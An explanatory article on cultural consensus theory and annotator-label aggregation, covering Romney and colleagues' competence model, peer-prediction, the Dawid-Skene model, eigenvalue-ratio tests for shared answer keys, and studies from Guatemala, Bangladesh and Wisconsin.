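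| Better informant | Other informant | Chance of this if the answer is "true" | Chance of this if it is "false" | Probability that the answer is "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| false | true | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| false | false | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

When the two informants disagree, the better informant's answer is six times as likely to be right as the other's, which gives it a probability of 0.86. That probability rises to 0.93 when they agree, so the other informant's answer still provides some evidence.

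For true-false questions, the calculation amounts to a weighted vote in which each informant's weight is the natural logarithm of (1 + D)/(1 − D), where D is the informant's competence. An informant with a competence of 0 has no weight, one with a competence of 0.2 has a weight of 0.4, and one with a competence of 0.8 has a weight of 2.2. One informant with a competence of 0.8 therefore outvotes five with a competence of 0.2 but loses to six.

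### Trying it on tests with a known key

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. They gave 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, a general-knowledge test of 40 true-false statements, such as "Albany is the capital of New York". They first estimated each student's competence without the answer key, using the match rates of all 820 pairs of students. They then graded the tests with the key and corrected the scores for guessing. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.93. The model also recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions.

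They repeated the calculation with only four of the students, two who had done well and two who had done badly. Students 5 and 9 gave the same answer to 34 of the 40 questions, a match rate of 0.85, or 0.70 after the correction. Students 2 and 5 matched on 27 questions and students 2 and 9 on 25, for corrected rates of 0.35 and 0.25. From these three students alone, student 5's estimated competence would be the square root of 0.35 × 0.70 / 0.25, or 0.99. Adding student 29 gave three more match rates and lowered the estimate to 0.90.

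| Student | Competence estimated from these four students | Competence estimated from all 41 | Competence calculated from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 29 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Using the estimates in the first column, the model recovered 37 of the 40 answers. An ordinary vote would have done nearly as well, although Romney and colleagues call the result remarkable. On 30 of the questions, at least three of the four students agreed, and the majority was always right. The weights mattered only on the other ten, where the students split two against two. The model got seven of these right, and tossing a coin would have got about five. Two of the model's three errors were on questions where students 5 and 2 disagreed with students 9 and 29. The model had overestimated student 5's knowledge relative to student 9's,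 although the two had the same test score.

Weighting people's answers by competence helps more when competence varies widely and people who are guessing far outnumber the few who are knowledgeable. When everyone knows about the same amount, the model gives nearly the same answers as a majority vote, but it also estimates how certain each answer is.

### How many informants are enough

The number of informants a researcher needs depends on how much they know, how certain the researcher wants to be of each answer, and what share of the questions must reach that certainty. Romney and colleagues calculated the minimum for true-false questions. If the informants' average competence is 0.7, nine are enough to determine the correct answers to at least 95% of the questions, with 99% confidence in each answer. The same standard requires 14 informants if average competence is 0.6, and 23 if it is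 0.5. Determining the answers to 99% of the questions with 99.9% confidence requires 16 informants at a competence of 0.7 and 12 at 0.8.

A reader can check the figure of nine by hand. An informant with a competence of 0.7 is right 85% of the time on a true-false question, so each vote for "true" multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If "true" wins by three votes, the odds are about 180 to 1, which is more than 99% confidence. Nine informants produce a margin of three or more for the right answer when at least six of them are right, which happens 97% of the time. Seven informants reach that margin 93% of the time. Eight reach the required confidence only 89% of the time, because an even number of voters can't produce a margin of three and so needs a margin of four. For this reason, Romney and colleagues warn that adding an informant can slightly lower the share of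 questions settled, and that their figures are only a rough guide.

These samples are very small compared with the 300 to 1,000 people that textbooks on psychological testing recommended. Romney and colleagues think fewer are enough because their assumptions are strict, their informants agree strongly, and they want only one answer to each question rather than a precise position on a scale. Nine informants are therefore enough only if the assumptions hold. If three of the nine learned their answers from the same relative, the researcher has fewer than nine independent answers, and the calculated confidence is too high.

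The form of the question also affects how much each answer reveals. Two people guessing on a true-false question will match half the time, but two people filling in a blank will rarely match unless both know the answer. When Romney and colleagues gave the general-knowledge test in fill-in-the-blank form, they found that one blank was about as reliable as five true-false questions. Researchers who use this format should not count two empty answers as a match.

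### Does agreement show knowledge?

Romney and colleagues report two more tests with a known key, both multiple-choice class exams. In a history of psychology class of 60 students, the competence estimated from agreement correlated at 0.978 with the competence calculated from the key. In a class of 35 on the psychology of humour, the correlation was 0.89.

These correlations show that a teacher without the key can reproduce the grades she would have given with it, but not that the grades measure knowledge. She calculates both grades from the same answers, so a student who makes lucky guesses scores higher against the key and also matches the good students more often. The two grades will therefore be close even when much of the difference between students is luck.

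Luck can account for much of the difference in people's estimated competence. If all 41 students at Irvine had had a competence of exactly 0.5, chance alone would have given their estimates a standard deviation of about 0.14 on a test of 40 true-false questions. The actual standard deviation, calculated from the key, was 0.19. Comparing the squares of these figures shows that luck could explain about half of the variance among the students.

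*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) raises this problem for studies that compare informants. It cites earlier work by Weller, one of the model's creators, showing that the model gives people different competence estimates, sometimes substantially different, even when they all know the same amount. The paper provides a test of whether the estimates vary more than they would if there were no real differences, with tables of cutoffs for various kinds of datasets. Researchers should check that their estimates pass this test before they claim, for example, that older people know more about plants.

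Luck affects the answer key less than it affects the ranking of informants. If everyone has a competence of 0.5 and answers 20 true-false questions, estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 will be quite common. The person with the higher estimate then gets nearly three times the weight of the other, although both know the same amount. Over a large group these errors mostly cancel out, so the key may still be right. They don't cancel out when a company judges annotators individually, so if it dismisses the lowest scorers after a 20-question trial, it may dismiss people who were just unlucky.

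The anthropologist Boster had already separated knowledge from luck by asking the same people twice. He studied the Aguaruna of Peru, who grow many varieties of manioc, a starchy root. He led informants through gardens, stopped at each plant and asked what kind of manioc it was. Some people agreed with the group much more often than others did. When he retested his informants, the people who had agreed most with the group also agreed most with their own earlier answers. If their high agreement had been luck, it would not have predicted their later consistency. Romney and colleagues cite this result as support for inferring knowledge from consensus.

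A person can be consistently wrong, for example by always calling one variety of manioc by the name of another. But that person will disagree with everyone who doesn't make the same mistake. Boster found that people who were more consistent also agreed more with others, as one would expect if some people had learned the shared names and others were unsure of them. The evidence is particularly good for names, because the right name for a variety of manioc is whatever the Aguaruna call it. It is weaker for beliefs about which plants cure a fever, because a whole community can be consistent and unanimous but mistaken.

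Other evidence comes from groups expected to know more about a subject. Aguaruna women agreed more about manioc than men did. In a Mexican town, Garro found that healers and older women agreed more about illnesses than non-healers and younger women. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) tested a later version of the model, the general Condorcet model, in a recognition memory experiment. They varied the conditions that should affect each quantity it estimates, and found that its estimates of competence, response habits and the answer key were valid.

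Boster found that women from the same family or residential group agreed with one another more than with unrelated women. If, as the model assumes, a single answer key and individual competence explained all the agreement, they would agree no more than any two equally knowledgeable women. Either they had learned some local names of their own or they shared some mistakes, and their answers were not fully independent. Later versions of the model can estimate several answer keys, but the 1986 version has only one.

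A developer can copy Boster's method by showing annotators some of the same items again a few weeks later. This is worth doing because annotators are often inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language-labelling tasks in which people contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time.

### When most people are wrong

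When the model used the answers of all 41 students, it got only one question wrong. It marked as true the statement that an actor named Burton played Spartacus in the film, as most of the students had, but Kirk Douglas played the part. Romney and colleagues say that nearly all the probabilities the model calculated were so close to 0 or 1 as to be uninteresting, so it presumably gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1. The question also lowered the estimated competence of the students who answered it correctly, because their answer matched fewer of the others'. Romney and colleagues say that no method can guard completely against such errors, and advise against relying too much on the model's answer to any single question.

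More informants would not have helped. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less reliable if each voter is more likely to be wrong. The consensus model improves on a simple majority by giving knowledgeable people more weight, but it identifies them by their agreement with others. On a question that only a few people can answer, it may not give those people enough weight to outvote the rest.

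Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to recover the correct answer from such a minority. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer, and the method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When Prelec and colleagues asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly said yes. These people knew it was a large, historic city in the state, and they expected nearly everyone to agree with them. The people who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no and expected to be in the minority. Fewer people said yes than the group had predicted on average, so the "surprisingly popular" answer was no.

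The method works because people can imagine how others would answer if the facts were different. Suppose 60% of people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and 90% would say yes if it were. People know roughly how many would say yes in each case, but they aren't sure which case is real, so their predictions fall somewhere between 60% and 90%. The actual figure is 60%, so yes is less popular than predicted and no is more popular, even though yes wins the vote. When the same people considered whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is, yes won the vote and was also more popular than predicted.

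Asking people how confident they are does not always identify the right answer. On the Philadelphia question, the people who said yes were about as confident as the people who said no. Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence together are not always enough, by constructing two questions on which perfectly rational people give the same votes with the same confidence, even though the right answer is yes to one and no to the other.

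They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote overall and 48% fewer on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so contained little information. The art questions show that a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work that cost $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Most of the professionals knew that expensive works are rare and guessed low when unsure, so the vote counted the same shared knowledge once for each person who used it.

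If the Irvine students had predicted one another's answers, the method might have got the Spartacus question right. It would have worked if those who thought of Burton expected most others to agree and those who remembered Douglas expected to be outnumbered.

McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, compared a statistical version of this idea with a modern version of the consensus model on the same studies. The modern version drops the assumption that all questions are equally hard. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, both between 0 and 1, and calculates competence on that question as

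D = θ(1 − δ) / [θ(1 − δ) + δ(1 − θ)]

A person with an ability of 0.7 then has a competence of 0.7 on a question of difficulty 0.5, but only 0.37 on one of difficulty 0.8. The model also estimates how likely each person is to answer "true" when guessing.

This version did better than the Spartacus question would suggest. Across 220 participants, its estimates of competence had a correlation of 0.74 with real accuracy, against 0.79 for the peer-prediction model, and in most of the studies it recovered about as many right answers. But when McCoy and Prelec reversed the coding of half the questions in each study, swapping "true" and "false", the consensus model did no better than chance in four of the seven studies, while the peer-prediction model was hardly affected. McCoy and Prelec explain that the consensus model had relied partly on each person's inclination to say "true", which was no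 longer consistent once half the answers were reversed. In the state capitals studies, for instance, every question named the largest city in the state, so people who didn't know the answer were tempted to say "true".

Peer prediction depends on some people knowing a fact that others don't, and many disagreements about categories aren't like that. Suppose that 20% of a group count whales as fish, while the group's average prediction was that 10% would. The surprisingly popular answer is that a whale is a fish, but the minority may know nothing about whales that the majority doesn't. They might use the word "fish" more broadly. A developer could sensibly use the method to find out whether a skin lesion is malignant, but not to decide what "fish" should mean.

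### The model that machine learning uses

Developers who combine annotators' labels usually use a method seven years older than the consensus model. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) set out to estimate how often different observers make mistakes when they record facts about patients whose true condition nobody knows. The doctors' records are like the students' answers to a test whose answer key is lost.

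Their model gives each observer a table of error rates instead of a single competence. For each true category, the table lists the probability that the observer will choose each label. The model also estimates how common each category is. Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a type of labelling software, describes the calculation as two alternating steps. One step uses the current error rates to estimate the probability of each label for each item. The other compares each observer's answers with those probabilities and revises the error rates. The program can start from a vote count, and it repeats the steps until the figures stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this procedure slow but sure.

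A table of error rates is useful when people make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose Ana and Ben are marking insults, and half of the comments they see are insults. Ana marks 95% of the insults, but also 40% of the harmless comments. Ben marks only 60% of the insults, but just 2% of the harmless comments. Ana is right 77.5% of the time and Ben 79%, so the consensus model would give them almost equal competences, 0.55 and 0.58, and almost equal weights. But in the Dawid-Skene model, the odds that a comment is an insult would rise 30-fold when Ben marks it as one and only 2.4-fold when Ana does.

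The Dawid-Skene model can also make use of an annotator who has confused the "yes" and "no" keys, because it can learn that this person's "yes" means "no". The consensus model cannot represent such a person because it does not allow a competence below zero. According to the documentation for the statistical software Stan, the Dawid-Skene model is also easy to extend to data in which some annotators have not labeled every item. This is important in machine learning, where a dataset may have thousands of annotators who each see only a few items.

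The consensus model has other advantages, most of which come from its simplicity. It estimates one number for each person, while the Dawid-Skene model with ten categories estimates 90, which is too many for a study with nine informants and forty questions. The consensus model can also handle fill-in-the-blank answers such as Boster's manioc names, for which nobody could list all the possible labels in advance. The pattern in its agreement matrix also usually shows when informants don't share a key, as it did when Romney and colleagues analysed Guatemalan beliefs about hot and cold remedies. The Dawid-Skene procedure produces a full set of labels and error rates whether or not they share one.

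The consensus model is a special case of Dawid and Skene's in which each person's errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers and all answers are equally common. According to Xu and Jurgens, models with full error tables typically do better than those with a single accuracy score for each annotator, but estimates can become unreliable when each annotator has labelled few items. They consider it a good compromise to assume that annotators are somewhat alike, so that everyone's data help to estimate each annotator's error rates.

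Both models still assume that every item has one true label, and that annotators who choose another label have made a mistake. Suppose a Tongan annotator labels photographs of sea animals using the category *ika* and marks the whales as fish, while everyone else marks them as not fish. The Dawid-Skene model would estimate a high error rate for her on animals that are not fish. It would then give less weight to all her "fish" labels, including those on herring.

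## Testing whether a group shares one scheme

Like the Dawid-Skene model, the consensus model would penalise the Tongan annotator for using the category *ika*. But users of the consensus model can check whether she and the other annotators share an answer key, because a shared key produces a recognisable pattern in the agreement matrix.

### A table with one pattern

Suppose three students have competences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If they share a key, the corrected agreement between any two of them is the product of their competences, so the agreement matrix is a multiplication table:

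| | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| **0.6** | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| **0.4** | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row. The bottom row, for instance, is half the top row. A single list of scores (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) therefore reproduces the whole table. Factor analysis finds such a list, subtracts the table it produces, and then finds the list that best fits what is left. Each list is a factor, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. Here the first eigenvalue is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 1.16, and the second is zero because nothing is left.

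Real answers never fit a single factor perfectly, because people sometimes match by luck. Romney and colleagues therefore look for a first factor that is several times as large as the second and has only positive scores, followed by small factors that shrink slowly. In their general-knowledge test at Irvine, the first five factors had eigenvalues of 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The first is about five times the second, and the rest are nearly level, as expected if they came from luck.

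Researchers usually interpret "several times" as a ratio of at least three. *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus* (Aunger 1999) lists this condition with two others, a reasonably high mean competence and no negative scores. The number three isn't derived from the mathematics, and McCoy and Prelec call it a heuristic. Four of their eight datasets had ratios between 2.62 and 2.81, but the consensus model still performed well on them. These four covered state capitals, trivia and art prices, where each question has one right answer. A low ratio can come from a mistake that some people share, such as thinking that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, or from a short questionnaire, in which luck plays a larger part.

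A high ratio means little unless the condition about negative scores is also met. In *Cultural Mixture Modeling*, Mueller and Veinott (2008) applied the test to 19 US Senate votes from 2005 and 2006 that mattered to the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions. The first factor was 25 times as large as the second, but more than half of the senators had negative scores. Democrats and Republicans had mostly voted in opposite ways, so a single factor could describe the split very well, with positive scores for one party and negative scores for the other.

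### Hot and cold remedies in Guatemala

Romney and colleagues used Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town of 21,000 people to show what a failed test looks like. Her informants classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, and as needing hot or cold medicines. "Hot" and "cold" here are qualities that people attribute to foods and remedies, in a tradition that goes back to the Greek theory of bodily humours.

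| | Contagion | Hot or cold remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Share of variance explained by the first four factors | 0.69, 0.08, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.23, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Negative scores on the first factor | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between two informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Diseases with a unanimous answer | 9 | 0 |

The informants clearly shared one answer key for which diseases are contagious. The first factor was more than eight times as large as the second, and mean competence was 0.82. Everyone agreed that measles, smallpox and whooping cough were contagious and that six other diseases, including arthritis and diabetes, were not.

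On remedies, the first two factors were almost the same size, and nearly half of the informants had negative scores. The informants split 12 to 11 on both diabetes and cancer. To check whether they belonged to two subcultures, Romney and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 12 who had positive scores. This again produced two factors of similar size, 0.24 and 0.22, and some negative scores. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicines.

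People can therefore share a scheme for one property of a disease but not for another. A developer who collected hot and cold labels from these informants and took the majority would still get a label for all 27 diseases, but the one for diabetes would depend on a single vote.

Mueller and Veinott later reanalysed Weller's data with a method that allows several answer keys. They again found one group for contagion, but two for remedies. The two groups tended to agree about 13 diseases and disagree about the other 14. On those 14, one group mostly assigned hot treatments to contagious diseases and cold treatments to the rest, with a correlation of 0.79. The other group did the opposite, with a correlation of −0.85. The second correlation adds little to the first, because Mueller and Veinott chose these diseases for the groups' disagreement, but that choice did not guarantee that either group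 would follow contagion. Misreading the question does not seem to explain the split, since women who swapped hot and cold would have reversed their answers on all 27 diseases.

If there were two groups, it is not surprising that Romney and colleagues missed them. When two keys agree on about half the questions, people who use different keys match no more often than chance. Two groups of similar size then produce two factors of similar size, and small chance differences determine who gets a positive score on the first factor. The 12 people with positive scores could easily have been a mixture of both groups. The original test correctly showed that the informants had no single scheme for remedies, but it could not show whether they had two schemes or none. With only 23 people, the reanalysis does not settle this either.

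### How two schemes can pass

Two schemes can also pass the test. Suppose two groups of three people answer the same true-false questions about sea animals. Each group has its own key, and each person has a competence of 0.8 in her own group's key. The keys match on 75% of the questions. They might match on herring and crabs, for example, but not on whales.

Corrected agreement within a group is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two people from different groups also have a corrected agreement of 0.64 on the questions where the keys agree. Where the keys differ, it is −0.64, because what one person knows is the opposite of what the other knows. The average over all questions is 0.75 × 0.64 − 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.32. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, prove a similar rule for answers on a continuous scale. The correlation between two people is the product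 of each person's correlation with their own key and the correlation between the keys. Here that product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

Each person's row in the agreement matrix then has three entries of 0.64, including the diagonal entry, and three of 0.32. The first factor gives everyone the same score, and its eigenvalue is the sum of a row, 3 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.32 = 2.88. The second factor gives the two groups opposite scores, and its eigenvalue is 3 × 0.64 − 3 × 0.32 = 0.96. The ratio is exactly 3. Everyone has a competence of 0.69, so these six people meet all of Aunger's conditions even though they have two schemes. Thirty people in each group would also give a ratio of 3, so adding more people does not help.

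The result also depends on how the software treats the diagonal. A person agrees perfectly with herself whatever she knows, so the example puts 0.64 on the diagonal, the square of each person's true competence in her own group's key. In a real study, the software has to estimate this figure from the rest of the table. If a program left the diagonal at 1, the ratio would be about 2.5 and the same six people would fail the test.

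For two groups of equal size and competence, the ratio depends only on how much their keys overlap:

| Questions on which the keys agree | Eigenvalue ratio | Scores on the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | all positive |
| 75% | 3 | all positive |
| 60% | 1.5 | all positive |
| 50% | 1 | unstable |
| 25% | 3 | half negative |
| 10% | 9 | half negative |

The Guatemalan answers about remedies are close to the 50% row, and the Senate votes resemble the bottom row. The top row is the worrying one for a developer, because people who live in the same society usually agree about most things. If they disagree about only one question in ten, the test will not detect the disagreement.

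A small minority is even harder to detect. Suppose 18 people use one key and 2 use the other, with everything else unchanged. The first eigenvalue is now 11.87 and the second 0.93, a ratio of about 12.7. Estimated competence is 0.80 for the 18, which is correct, but about 0.43 for the other two, even though they know their own key just as well.

The consensus model has scored the two people's different scheme as ignorance, so together they count for less than one member of the majority in the weighted vote that produces the answer key. If 16 of the 18 say that a whale is not a fish and everyone else says it is, the model's odds against "fish" are more than a trillion to one.

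Something like this could have happened in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. For *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009) asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after birth, the leading cause of maternal death worldwide. They left the 14 professionally trained birth attendants out of the consensus analysis. The remaining 135 people, lay women and traditional birth attendants, passed the test, with a ratio of 5.5, all positive scores and a mean competence of 0.59.

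The trained attendants' answers differed significantly from the traditional attendants' on only 6% of the questions, and from the lay women's on 9%. There may be more real differences, since with 14 trained attendants only very large ones could meet the strict statistical threshold that Sibley and colleagues used. Even so, the answers overlapped so much that all 149 people would probably have passed the test as one group. The majority would then have decided the disputed questions, some of which were about life-threatening conditions. For example, 84% of the lay women said that malevolent spirits cause excessive bleeding, and none of the trained attendants did. Nearly all the trained attendants said that a retained placenta causes forceful bleeding, but only about a third of the others agreed.

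Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues (2008), in *When there is more than one answer key*, found two sets of beliefs in the same project, one associated with the traditional attendants and the other with the trained ones. The researchers in Matlab knew in advance that training might matter. A developer who has only annotators' ID numbers would not know how to divide the annotators into groups.

### Does the method assume what it finds?

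Aunger objects to consensus analysis as a whole. He argues that it can't show that a set of beliefs is shared, because researchers have to know that before they use it. He tested the method on interviews about which foods people avoid, with 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He varied the sample (for instance, by removing the youngest informants), the choice of questions and the coding of answers. Each time, the standard analysis produced a significantly different set of shared beliefs. People's competence also changed depending on whom he grouped them with, as in the example of the 18 and the 2.

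Some of this is unsurprising, since small samples vary and removing a group's youngest members changes the group. Aunger concedes that some of his procedures were irregular by the standards of consensus researchers. But he found that random samples from a single ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different ethnic groups. A researcher with one sample from each group could easily have mistaken chance variation for a cultural difference.

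Aunger also argues that agreement is a poor sign of a shared cultural system. Boster and Weller asked Americans to classify foods as hot or cold in the humoral sense, and found that they agreed with each other as much as people from a culture that has such a system. The Americans had apparently relied on what they knew about spicy food and which dishes people serve warm. The Guatemalans had a humoral tradition but did not agree. The source of the Americans' agreement may not matter to a developer who only wants to predict how they will label foods. But a chatbot that used the same data to explain what Americans believe about humours would describe a belief system they don't have.

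Researchers have not applied the thresholds consistently either. Romney and colleagues hesitated to call general knowledge a cultural pattern despite a ratio above five and a mean competence of 0.54. Aunger points out that other studies, including one that Romney co-wrote, claimed consensus with lower competence and ratios of about 2.5.

Defenders of the method reply that the model predicts the agreement matrix by assuming a single answer key, so a matrix that doesn't match the prediction is evidence against that assumption. Romney and colleagues wrote in 1986 that when data violate the assumptions, researchers should conclude that the subject is not culturally defined, that the informants lack common knowledge of it, or that something else has gone wrong. In the same journal supplement as Aunger's article, Romney used Weller's Guatemalan data again to demonstrate the method. The analysis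 does not always find consensus, since the informants' answers met its test for contagion but not for remedies.

This reply answers the charge of circularity when a group fails, but not when one passes. Gatewood (2012), in *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge*, explains that the first eigenvalue must be large if the model's assumptions hold. But it can also be large when they don't hold, as the two groups of three people show. Aunger is therefore right that a researcher needs some other reason to believe in a single scheme. He goes too far in concluding that the method adds nothing of value, since a clear failure, such as the one on remedies, can correct a researcher who expected agreement.

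### Before trusting the weights

Before weighting annotators differently or dismissing the lowest scorers, a developer should check whether the low scorers agree with one another. People who know little should match only slightly more often than chance. In the example of the 18 and the 2, the model predicts a corrected agreement of 0.43 × 0.43, or about 0.19, between the two low scorers, which means they should give the same answer on 59% of the questions. They actually do so on 82%. The extra agreement suggests that they share some knowledge the others lack, or have copied from the same source. Luck is very unlikely to produce so large a gap on 100 questions, but it could do so for some pair in the table on 20, so a short trial is not enough to tell.

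Boster's retest can also show whether a low scorer is using a different scheme or doesn't know the answers, even when there is only one low scorer. Someone who knows 80% of an answer key and guesses the rest afresh each time will repeat about 90% of her true-false answers, while someone who knows only 43% will repeat about 72%. Since people can also be consistently wrong, the developer should ask a consistent low scorer to explain a few of her answers.

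If the developer knows the annotators' languages, regions or occupations, it can also repeat the test with equal numbers from each group. With two people from each side of the example, the ratio falls from 12.7 to 3, and everyone's competence is 0.69. The two low scorers had done badly because there were so few of them. Sibley and colleagues also compared their subgroups question by question and tested whether people agreed more within a subgroup than across subgroups. On average, two trained attendants gave the same answer 78% of the time, compared with 67% for unrelated pairs.

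These comparisons can only find divisions that somebody thought to record. Gatewood recommends also looking at the second factor, because it can reveal subcultures. If everyone who scores high on it comes from one region, the developer has found a division she hadn't thought to test. To judge whether the second factor is too large to be due to chance, she can simulate answers from a one-key model with the estimated competences and see how large their second factor is. Anders and colleagues use this kind of check to decide how many keys their model needs.

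The test works only if the informants answered independently. Researchers have begun to use consensus theory to study language models, as in *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026), and independence is a particular problem there. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the test to panels of four AI personas, one panel for each of 20 countries. With each of two language models, all 20 panels passed, and the median ratios were above 22. The test was meant to check that the personas had not split into unrelated caricatures, which is a reasonable use of it. But all four personas in a panel ran on the same model, so they might agree whatever people in that country think, and a high ratio among them is not evidence of a national consensus.

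Finally, a group can pass the test and still be divided on a particular question. Romney and colleagues report that the model classified all 27 Guatemalan diseases as contagious or not with a confidence above 0.9999. Yet 14 informants called tonsillitis contagious and 10 did not. An informant with the average competence of 0.82 should give the group's answer 91% of the time, so if the model were right about tonsillitis, ten or more of the 24 would get it wrong only about once in 50,000 surveys. It is much more likely that the question was unusually hard or that the informants had no single answer to it. A developer should mark such an item as disputed, even when the model's confidence is high.

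## Finding groups that hold different schemes

In the example of the 18 and the 2, the two low scorers have a corrected agreement of 0.64, while the consensus model predicts only 0.19. The difference, 0.45, is their residual agreement, the agreement beyond what the overall consensus predicts. Residual agreement is zero between two members of the majority and slightly below zero between a member of the majority and a low scorer.

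Researchers can use the same subtraction to compare groups chosen in advance. They calculate the residual agreement of every pair of people, then average it separately for pairs within a group and for pairs from different groups. If the members of a group still agree more with one another than with outsiders, they share something that the consensus leaves out.

### Fishing experts in Wisconsin

*Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, by Medin, Ross and colleagues, used residual agreement to compare two groups of 16 expert fishermen in north central Wisconsin. One group was Menominee, a Native American people whose reservation has many lakes and rivers. The other was "majority culture", Americans of European descent who lived nearby. Both groups averaged about 40 years of experience and used the same methods to catch mostly the same fish, so the comparison avoids a weakness of the one between Itza'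 elders and Michigan students, who differed in expertise as well as culture. The fishermen's aims did differ somewhat. The Menominee cared more about fishing for food, while the majority-culture experts cared more about sport and more often released what they caught.

Each of the 32 experts sorted cards naming 44 local fish into groups that "go together by nature", then merged and split the groups, as in the mammal study. The researchers correlated the taxonomies of every pair of experts. The first two eigenvalues were 18.4 and 2.4, a ratio of 7.6, and nobody had a negative score, so by the usual test the experts shared one scheme.

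After Medin and colleagues subtracted the agreement that the consensus predicted, the Menominee experts still agreed with one another significantly more than with the majority-culture experts. The majority-culture experts showed no such pattern. The researchers concluded that everyone shared a common scheme and that the Menominee also shared another way of organising fish.

The Menominee also had a lower average score on the first factor, 0.68 against 0.82. The task may have lowered their scores; unlike the two low scorers in the earlier example, they were not outnumbered. Four of the Menominee experts declined to merge or split their first groups. The procedure was designed to recover a taxonomy, but most of these four had sorted by habitat, which mixes fish from different families and leaves no obvious way to build larger groups. Because the four gave only one level of groups, their answers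 contained less of the detail that the correlations depend on.

The researchers also asked the experts to explain their groups:

| Kind of reason | Majority-culture experts | Menominee experts |
|---|---|---|
| Kinship or body form, such as "bass family" | 62% | 33% |
| Use or value, such as "game fish" | 32% | 27% |
| Ecology, such as "river fish" | 6% | 40% |

Twelve majority-culture experts described one of their groups of fish as undesirable or "garbage fish", compared with five Menominee experts. Only the majority-culture experts put suckers, a family of bottom-feeding fish, in this category. Trout were near other prized fish in the majority-culture experts' combined taxonomy, but near other river fish in the Menominee taxonomy.

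The two groups' taxonomies matched the scientific one about equally well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.60, so agreement with science is no reason to prefer either. The reasons the experts gave were more informative than the sortings alone. In both groups, a fish's position in the combined sorting was related to its size, but no expert mentioned size. Medin and colleagues think this is because bait fish are small and game fish are large.

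### The same knowledge, organised differently

To test whether the majority-culture experts ignored habitat because they knew less about it, Medin and colleagues asked 15 experts from each group how 21 of the species affect one another. The experts had about an hour to consider 420 possible effects, so they had to answer quickly. The Menominee reported 62% of the possible effects and the majority-culture experts 46%. The groups did not differ on simple food chains, but the Menominee named more cases in which one fish helps another. Majority-culture experts tended to think of adult fish, so they would say that northern pike eat walleyes, for example, but not that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

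The difference disappeared when the researchers asked about habitat directly, telling 14 experts from each group to put together the fish that live together. The first eigenvalue was 9.5 times the second, and neither group had significantly more residual agreement within itself than with the other.

About a year after asking about effects, Medin and colleagues repeated 34 of the pairs at a slower pace, allowing about 30 seconds for each. The majority-culture experts reported an average of 29.3 effects, up from 17.3 for the same pairs. The Menominee average rose only from 28.3 to 32.6, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The researchers concluded that the groups had much the same knowledge but organised it differently, so different facts came to mind first.

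The slower questions are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had included them as filler in an interview about fishing practices and only later compared the answers with the earlier ones, some of which came from different people. Fourteen people per group are also too few to rule out a moderate difference. But the results show that the majority-culture experts knew far more about ecology than their first sorting suggested.

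A developer who trained a system on the first sorting would learn what each group thinks of first. That is useful for a fishing guide that has to describe a lake in terms its readers find natural. But the first sorting doesn't show that majority-culture experts are unaware of which fish live in rivers, or that they would reject classifying fish by habitat if a task called for it.

### Models with several answer keys

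Residual agreement can reveal a difference between known groups, but it is not enough by itself to divide people whose groups are unknown. Models with several answer keys infer the groups from the answers alone. They assume that each person uses one key, and they jointly estimate the keys, which key each person uses, and each person's competence.

This is like the teacher's problem with the lost answer key, except that she also doesn't know which students learned from the same textbook. If she did, she could estimate a separate key for each textbook, and with those keys she could match each student to the one that best fits the student's answers. Without either, she can start with a guess about the groups, estimate their keys, reassign the students, and repeat until the groups stop changing. Statistical software often uses more elaborate methods, but they rely on the same dependence between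 groups and keys.

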